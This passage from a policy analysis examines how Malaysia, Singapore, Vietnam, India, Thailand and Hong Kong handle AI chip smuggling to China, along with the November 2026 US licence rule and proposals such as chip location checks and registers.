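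The rule uses the same measure as US regulations, total processing performance, with a main threshold of 4,800. An A100 scores just under 5,000 and an H100 more than three times that, so the rule covers both, along with servers that contain them. According to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter must submit a form at least 30 days before the shipment, stating the chip model, the end user and the final destination. Customs entries often lack these details, so the completed forms could be very useful to investigators.

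The guideline also covers free zones, where traders can store goods without paying import duty. Someone who knowingly breaks the rule risks up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million ringgit (about $2.4 million), or both. A company can face twice that fine.

The legal text is narrower than the announcement. Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), exporters must notify the ministry if they know or reasonably suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity". A restricted activity is work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), likewise describes the directive's purpose as restricting chips that may be used in weapons-related activities.

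A trader caught sending H100s to a commercial AI company in Shenzhen could therefore argue that they had no duty to notify. The argument would be weaker if the buyer were a university with a missile programme. MITI reads the rule more broadly, and its guideline tells exporters to file the form for any chip that meets the technical specifications. A Malaysian court might still follow the text of the directive rather than the guideline.

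Malaysia says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but the directive requires permit applicants to supply a re-export licence from the originating country. An exporter who cannot get a US licence for China will therefore struggle to get a Malaysian permit.

The rule came too late for much of the trade that C4ADS found, because it covers only the last five and a half months of 2023-2025. It also relies on exporters to report their shipments, which smugglers won't do, so customs officers still have to find the goods. Once they do, they no longer need to prove a breach of US law. A trader who disguises the goods may also have made a false customs declaration, which was already a serious offence.

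Officials know much less about what enters the country. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, according to *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026). It does not require data centres to reveal their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

### Is Malaysia investigating?

On 10 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. But three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether the company's chips had left Malaysia. It added that its earlier visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant had been routine monitoring and had not cleared the company.

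On 19 November, deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips routed through the country had been re-exported lawfully (Alhadjri and Zain 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). In an earlier statement linked in the article, the home minister said police had been looking into alleged diversion since April 2025.

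These statements are consistent if the police were investigating other companies, or if a customs check does not count as an investigation. Sixteen months after Malaysia introduced its permit rule, its government had not announced any convictions under it. Malaysia may have deterred some traders, but nobody outside the government can tell without figures for permits, refusals and seizures.

### Singapore's server fraud case

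Singapore has gone further in court, bringing a fraud case after an anonymous tip about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps onward. Police raided several premises on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. In March, prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). That is about 29 times the value of the 50 shipments in the C4ADS findings.

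Most of the charges concern the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean technology companies. Its chief executive Alan Wei Zhaolun, finance chief Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The alleged statements date from November 2023 to February 2025, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). The third man charged in 2025, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out.

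Police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million ($43 million), which Wei allegedly bought with more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds. Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers say the sales involved suppliers and customers in several countries and changing regulations, according to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*.

The newest charges, from 13 November 2026, concern where the servers went next. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies linked to Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old director, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. If each of the 50 shipments in the C4ADS findings held one server, the alleged total is about 18 times as many.

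### Why fraud is easier to charge

Suppose a Singaporean trader tells Dell that it will run 20 servers itself, then sells them to a Malaysian company the following week. To prove fraud, prosecutors need the trader's message to Dell and evidence that the trader knew it was false. The later sale provides some of that evidence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the servers reached China or which chips were inside.

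An export-control charge requires more, because prosecutors would have to show that the servers were on Singapore's own list. To do that, they would have to establish the exact configuration of machines that have already left. At a press conference in March 2025, home affairs minister K Shanmugam could say only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He explained that Singapore could not see what happened beyond its borders.

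Singapore may not require a permit even for listed goods if they are only passing through. For some of these goods, it requires one only if they stay in a free trade zone for more than 21 days after arriving by air or 45 days after arriving by sea, or if they move between zones. If the servers were unlisted or qualified for this exemption, prosecutors might have no export offence to charge unless the sender knew or suspected a link to weapons.

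Fraud also carries a longer maximum prison sentence, 20 years compared with two for a first conviction for exporting listed goods without a permit.

Fraud charges also have weaknesses. Aperia could argue that it meant to use the servers, perhaps in a Malaysian data centre, and later changed its plans. The sale of 917 servers to two other companies makes this harder to believe, but a court would have to consider when Aperia decided to sell. Prosecutors may also need evidence from the suppliers, and Singaporean police struggled to get evidence from Supermicro in the separate Megaspeed investigation.

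A bigger weakness of Singapore's approach is that a trader who buys a used A100 in Malaysia and openly declares it as an A100 for Hong Kong commits no fraud, though the shipment may break US law. The approach suits large schemes with false end users much better than openly labelled shipments like those C4ADS found.

In October 2025, Singapore told traders to declare the brand, model, supplier and end use of their goods and to avoid generic descriptions, according to Singapore Customs' *Full Declaration of Product Information in Permit Applications* (2025). A trader who calls a server "computer parts" now risks trouble with customs, and giving a false model or end use is a misleading statement that prosecutors can use.

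### Vietnam, India and Thailand

Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade control in October 2025 that created a licensing system for exports of dual-use goods. Whether it covers an A100 depends on the lists of goods that officials draw up under it. The decree came a year after the last Etron shipment to Hong Kong, so it would not make those shipments unlawful in Vietnam. A credible licensing system could help Vietnam's case for leaving country group D:1.

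India has the oldest controls of the three. Exporters of goods on its dual-use list, SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies), apply to the Directorate General of Foreign Trade for licences. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, and SCOMET largely follows the Wassenaar list. An eight-H100 server should therefore need an Indian licence, but an A100 server probably would not.

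Bloomberg traced H100 servers from India to Russia in 2024, which suggests that having an export control list is not enough. Either the exporter had licences, officials did not treat the servers as listed goods, or nobody stopped them. Each explanation suggests that India would not reliably block a similar shipment to China.

Thailand's main law on dual-use exports, passed in 2019, targets goods linked to weapons of mass destruction. A server for an ordinary Chinese technology company does not obviously fall under it. This gap could matter a great deal if Bloomberg is right that the biggest scheme US prosecutors have described ran through a Bangkok company. Thai prosecutors could still look for false customs declarations or forged documents, as prosecutors in Singapore did.

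### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the usual next stop, and its government is the least likely to help enforce US export controls. It enforces United Nations sanctions but not those that individual countries impose. In October 2022 its leader, John Lee, gave this reason for not acting against a yacht linked to a Russian businessman under US sanctions. The same reasoning applies to chips shipped without a US export licence.

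Hong Kong's controls could in principle stop a large H100 server that arrived without a local licence. But the city is part of China, and its officials have little reason to help keep American chips from Chinese buyers. So the last realistic chance to seize a shipment is usually in the transit country, before the flight to Hong Kong.

### What the governments have to lose

Malaysia has the most money at stake. Data centres accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) of investment approvals in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of the total, up from 0.4% in 2021. People in the industry told Teoh that roughly half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that business may be lawful, so a crackdown that scared away every Chinese customer would do far more damage than stopping smuggling requires.

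Inaction is also expensive for Malaysia. Bankers said lenders had paused about half of all financing for new data-centre projects while waiting to see what Washington would do. Shares in YTL Power, whose group has a data-centre business that may be exposed to Megaspeed, fell by an eighth within a week.

Singapore depends more on its reputation. About 6,000 American companies operate there, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026), and many chose it partly for its reliable courts. It also trades heavily with China. Enforcing US controls directly would make Singapore look like an American agent, while ignoring them could lose it access to American technology. As a compromise, it tells companies to take foreign controls into account and prosecutes those that lie. It gave traders this advice in Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced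 Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025), and said the advice applied to all of Singapore's trading partners.

A Malaysian official might also reasonably object on grounds of sovereignty. The US sets its licence requirements alone and can change them overnight, as it did for the H200. The official could ask why local police should pursue a trader for selling a chip that Nvidia itself has been selling to China.

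The United States can penalize governments that refuse, however. In January 2025, American lawmakers called for strict licensing for countries that would not act against shipments to China, and named Singapore. In July, President Trump threatened a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods, one week before Malaysia announced its permit rule. Baker Botts' *Post Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* also describes closer US scrutiny of Malaysia and Thailand that year, and mentions reports that new chip limits were being prepared. The tariff threat may not have caused Malaysia's rule, since US officials had been asking for tighter tracking since March.

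### Help that did not arrive

American officials want these governments to do more, but Singapore says the Americans gave it little help in the Megaspeed case. After US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026, American officials did not approach Singapore about any local companies or people involved, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). The ministry gave that answer on 8 April, so American officials may have approached Singapore since then.

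Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate about why the Americans withheld evidence. They may have had good reasons, since prosecutors often keep evidence secret to protect a case. But US suppliers have the invoices, Singapore has the buyers' declarations, and Malaysia has the records of what left the country, so a case that needs all three can fail if one country withholds its part.

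Singapore is now discussing a way for "America [to] do its own enforcement", in the words of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, The Straits Times, 2026) gives no details of how this would work. The arrangement could give BIS officers faster access to company records in Singapore, but it would do less to help them find the servers, because the servers in both of Singapore's big investigations had already gone on to Malaysia.

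## Will the November 2026 licence rule close the routes?

The rule probably won't close the routes, though it should make the Malaysian one harder to use. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have generally needed a US licence to send a restricted chip to Malaysia, even if it will stay there. The rule restores a similar requirement for Vietnam but adds none for India, the third transit country in the C4ADS records. Much of the text instead deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and never take delivery of them.

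### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five. The requirement also applies when one company sells chips to another inside any of these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

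Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian operator nearby has to wait for one.

The rule also restores the older requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. It keeps the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule, so it applies to a server flown directly from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur. Some shipments already in transit got a 30-day grace period.

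BIS issued the 132-page rule without the usual notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) That authorship is unusual for an export rule, and it fits a Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), that the Commerce Department was rushing to look tough after stories that it had ignored smuggling. The report adds that the rule came out just as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping.

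The timing raises doubts about how long the rule will last. BIS suspended its 2025 rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies about six weeks after publishing it, in connection with a trade agreement with China. The new rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may then revise it.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore use an H100 in Malaysia that could not lawfully be sent to Shanghai. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology described the cloud as the easiest option for buyers who cannot get the hardware, and the House Select Committee on the CCP also found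 that China bypasses the chip controls this way.

*The Wall Street Journal* described one such arrangement in 2025. Aivres, the Californian company that later appeared in Megaspeed's records, sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat bought them after Aivres helped it sign up INF Tech, a Shanghai AI start-up, as the customer. INF Tech wanted the chips to train models for finance and science. Lawyers told the newspaper that the deal complied with US rules, according to PC Gamer's summary of the investigation.

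A deal like this would now need a licence because the chips are going to Indonesia. It would also need one under a new control on data centres anywhere in the world that provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000.

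TPP is the measure of chip speed that BIS also used in its H200 policy. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as an H200, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H100s. These would fill 95 eight-chip servers and use roughly a megawatt of power before cooling. For the Blackwell B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips. INF Tech's racks would total about seven times the limit.

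The older AI Diffusion Rule can be used to check the arithmetic. It would have let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under a simpler procedure, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* equates that limit to 1,700 H100s, which also works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

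The threshold is low enough to affect serious AI training. Will DePue estimated that training recent Chinese models took at least 500 Blackwells running for two to three months. With 330, the same work would still be possible but would take three to four and a half months. A developer could also rent from several operators. BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as one, but apparently not those in separate ones. Renting this way would suit running a finished model, since each site can answer different users, but a training run is difficult to split between unconnected sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

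The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a customer. BIS says these don't pose the same security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator would need to know what its Chinese customer was running.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule gives the 90 days to these data centres, although Johnson describes the period as applying to pending chip sales. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some rentals may continue. The wording on existing customers could be challenged in court. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", which is understandable given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

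The control could also increase smuggling. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia still wants the computing power, and may pay a dealer to bring the hardware into China. In 2025, buyers who could no longer get the H20 similarly turned to second-hand A100s and H100s.

### The three C4ADS routes

The table shows when a chip arriving in each country needs a licence under the new rule. It leaves out the onward flight to Hong Kong or the mainland, which has required a licence since 2022.

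| Country | In the C4ADS records? | Licence needed on arrival? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes | Yes, unless the buyer is American | New requirement |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | Older requirement restored |
| India | Yes | Only for Chinese-owned buyers or data centres above the rental threshold | No new requirement for ordinary buyers |
| Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia | No | Yes, unless the buyer is American | New requirement |

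The rule makes the most difference in Malaysia, and it also affects goods arriving there from other transit countries. For example, Beehive Tech Solutions, the Mumbai company that sent A100s to several Malaysian firms in 2024, would now need a US licence for such a shipment unless the buyer was American.

The rule covers Vietnam because it is in country group D:1, but President Trump has offered to consider taking it off that list. Vietnam is not in D:4 or D:5, so removal would end the licence requirement for ordinary buyers unless Commerce added Vietnam to the five named countries. If that requirement ended, Washington would be relaxing controls on one of the three routes C4ADS found while tightening them on another.

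India is the clearest gap in the rule. It is not in any of the three restored groups or among the five countries, so a distributor in Taiwan can still sell an H100 to an Indian-owned company in Mumbai without a licence. A Chinese-owned buyer still needs one, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Indian customs data already show large numbers of H100 servers passing through the country on the way to Russia, so India would be an obvious route for traders who can no longer use Malaysia.

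BIS could close that gap by naming India, but this would cause diplomatic friction, since India belongs to one of the favoured groups. Traders could then move again to another country the rule doesn't name, such as Japan, which prosecutors in Taiwan say was used in one scheme. Sanctions on Russia had the same problem. CNAS (2023) put sales of US chips to Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China at about $570 million in 2022.

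### What a licence on the first flight changes

In the invented example of the server that goes from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur and then Shenzhen, the Taiwanese distributor used to need a licence for the first flight only if it knew, or had reason to know, where the server would end up. Now it has to apply for one regardless of what it knows. Officials can look into the Malaysian buyer before the server leaves Taiwan, and ask why a company with no data centre wants it.

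The rule also makes the distributor easier to punish. Shipping to Malaysia without a licence is itself a violation, so BIS doesn't have to show that the distributor suspected the Chinese buyer. In the Supermicro case, the rule would have required licences for the first shipments to Company-1 if, as Bloomberg reported, the company was in Thailand. Officials would then have seen Company-1's orders growing at the same time as Supermicro's compliance staff did.

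Licensing officers might still have approved the applications. Company-1 allegedly had false leases and a friendly auditor, and someone who can deceive a server maker can send the same documents to the officers. Lying on a US licence application is itself an offence, but that won't worry a trader who expects to stay out of reach of American courts. BIS also has only a small staff to examine applications.

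The exemption for American buyers creates another loophole. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American companies. A front company like these could open a branch in Malaysia and claim the exemption. The main safeguard would then be the seller's report to BIS, which would name only the front company.

The rule has less effect on chips already abroad, including the billions of dollars' worth that Malaysia imported in 2025. Reselling one inside Malaysia now generally requires a licence, but customs officers don't check servers moved between warehouses in Penang. The rental control may even put more chips on the market. An operator that has to drop its Chinese customers in February could be left with idle servers and a large loan, and may be tempted to sell the servers to a trader offering cash.

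If C4ADS has the models and dates right, every flight to Hong Kong among its 50 openly labelled shipments already needed a licence, and the people who sent the chips apparently went ahead without one. The new rule can reduce the supply of chips to such traders, but someone still has to enforce the licence requirement to stop shipments like these.

### Nvidia's halt and the objections

Nvidia's first reported response went further than the rule. The company told server makers to stop shipping machines with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report of 26 November. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of that report, says Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until Nvidia and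 its partners had worked out how to comply.

If the report is right, the halt is a more effective barrier than a licence while it lasts, because it also stops orders that BIS would approve. But most of the harm falls on honest customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one executive complained of having no guidance on how to apply for a licence. Banks reportedly withheld about $500 million in credit from Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had agreed to supply computing power to ByteDance, according to Ghosh's *Nvidia Stops AI Server Shipments To These 4 Asian Countries* (2026).

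In Thailand, an industry source quoted in The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expected higher costs, delayed projects and an advantage for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can use the American exemption. The source also said that customers may pass their rented chips on to others, so a data centre would have to check its customers' customers. The complaint about competition is fair, because an exemption based on where a company is headquartered favours American firms, whatever its security purpose. It also gives local operators a reason to consider Chinese chips.

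Malaysia's government has sent mixed signals. It told data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which puts investment in the industry since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements. Calls for clearer guidance also appeared in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, in *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

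On 1 December trade minister Johari Ghani told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of who buys the chips. He has asked the United States for the buyers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable because American suppliers hold many of the invoices. But Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, and it could collect much of this information itself if it did.

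Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms the same day but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That position seems hard to put into practice, because the rule applies to American chips wherever they go and is strictest on non-American buyers. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that five days later he told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the effects, and that tens of thousands of jobs may be at stake. Singapore first responded by reviewing the measure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

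BIS has given these governments a reason to cooperate by warning in the rule that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, tougher licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. But the warning could also discourage governments from reporting smuggling networks. A government that reports a network admits there was one on its territory, and may worry that Washington will treat the admission as proof that it tolerated evasion.

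### Checks after the sale

C4ADS recommends lasting coordination between BIS and governments in the region, "meaningful post-sale end-user verification", and company compliance that continues after the sale. The advice is sensible but general. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more specific. It separates checks on where the chips are, who is using them and what for. A location check might have caught Company-1. Megaspeed's arrangement with Alibaba's subsidiary requires a check on who is using the chips, and the recommender exemption requires a check on what they are used for.

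Inspections take a lot of people. Once all 117 of Malaysia's approved projects are built, visiting each one twice a year would mean 234 checks a year, or about a year and a half's work for one BIS officer at the current pace.

### Chips that report where they are

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would automate part of this work. It would require exporters to build "chip security mechanisms", which could include regular location checks, into advanced chips and to report credible evidence of diversion. The bill was still a proposal when CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* described it.

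One way to check a chip's location is to time a message. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, while a reply from Johor can arrive within a few milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is still nearby. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy, so this check can raise false alarms.

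The method might add little to the price of a chip, but somebody would have to run the trusted computers and follow up missed replies. A smuggled chip can also stay offline. BIS would then learn that the chip had stopped replying but not where it went, which is still more than BIS usually knows now.

Trust is a bigger obstacle. CSIS asks whether the mechanisms would damage global confidence in American technology, and a foreign bank may well hesitate to buy a chip that reports to a computer the US government relies on. A requirement that applies before export would also not cover the A100s and H100s already in circulation. Nor would a location check have flagged INF Tech's servers, because they were in Indonesia.

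The Nation carried a report in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments. The trackers can help investigators follow a suspicious consignment, but a smuggler who repacks the servers may find them or leave them behind in the old box.

### A register, a cap and a bigger budget

A central register of chips and their owners, which Grunewald and Aird proposed in 2023, would largely meet Malaysia's request for names. Most of the burden would fall on sellers and owners, who would have to report every sale. The register would be only as accurate as those reports, and smugglers won't file them. It would be useful because inspectors could compare it with what they find. If the register places 800 servers in a warehouse and inspectors find 300, they know which serial numbers to look for.

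Rebuilding.tech suggested a cap on purchases instead. It would have cut the number of H100-equivalents that each firm in a country with a high risk of diversion could receive under the AI Diffusion Rule's simpler procedure from 1,700 a year to 200. BIS has since removed most of that rule. The cap would also have had little effect on the trade in the C4ADS records, because the average shipment was worth about as much as one server and a few small traders could have sent all 50 shipments without reaching the limit.

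The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS an extra $215 million a year, less than a tenth of what Company-1 spent on servers. Every other measure here needs people to carry it out, but the extra money won't help if the administration puts trade talks ahead of enforcement.

The cheapest measure would be for customs officers in Malaysia, Vietnam and India to search export declarations for chip names before the goods leave, much as C4ADS searched trade records to find the shipments it reported. This needs no new law, and BIS could send the officers a list of model numbers. The searches would probably work best at first, because traders would soon learn to write "computer parts" instead. Shipments would then be harder for both customs and C4ADS to find, but local authorities could prosecute traders for the false descriptions.
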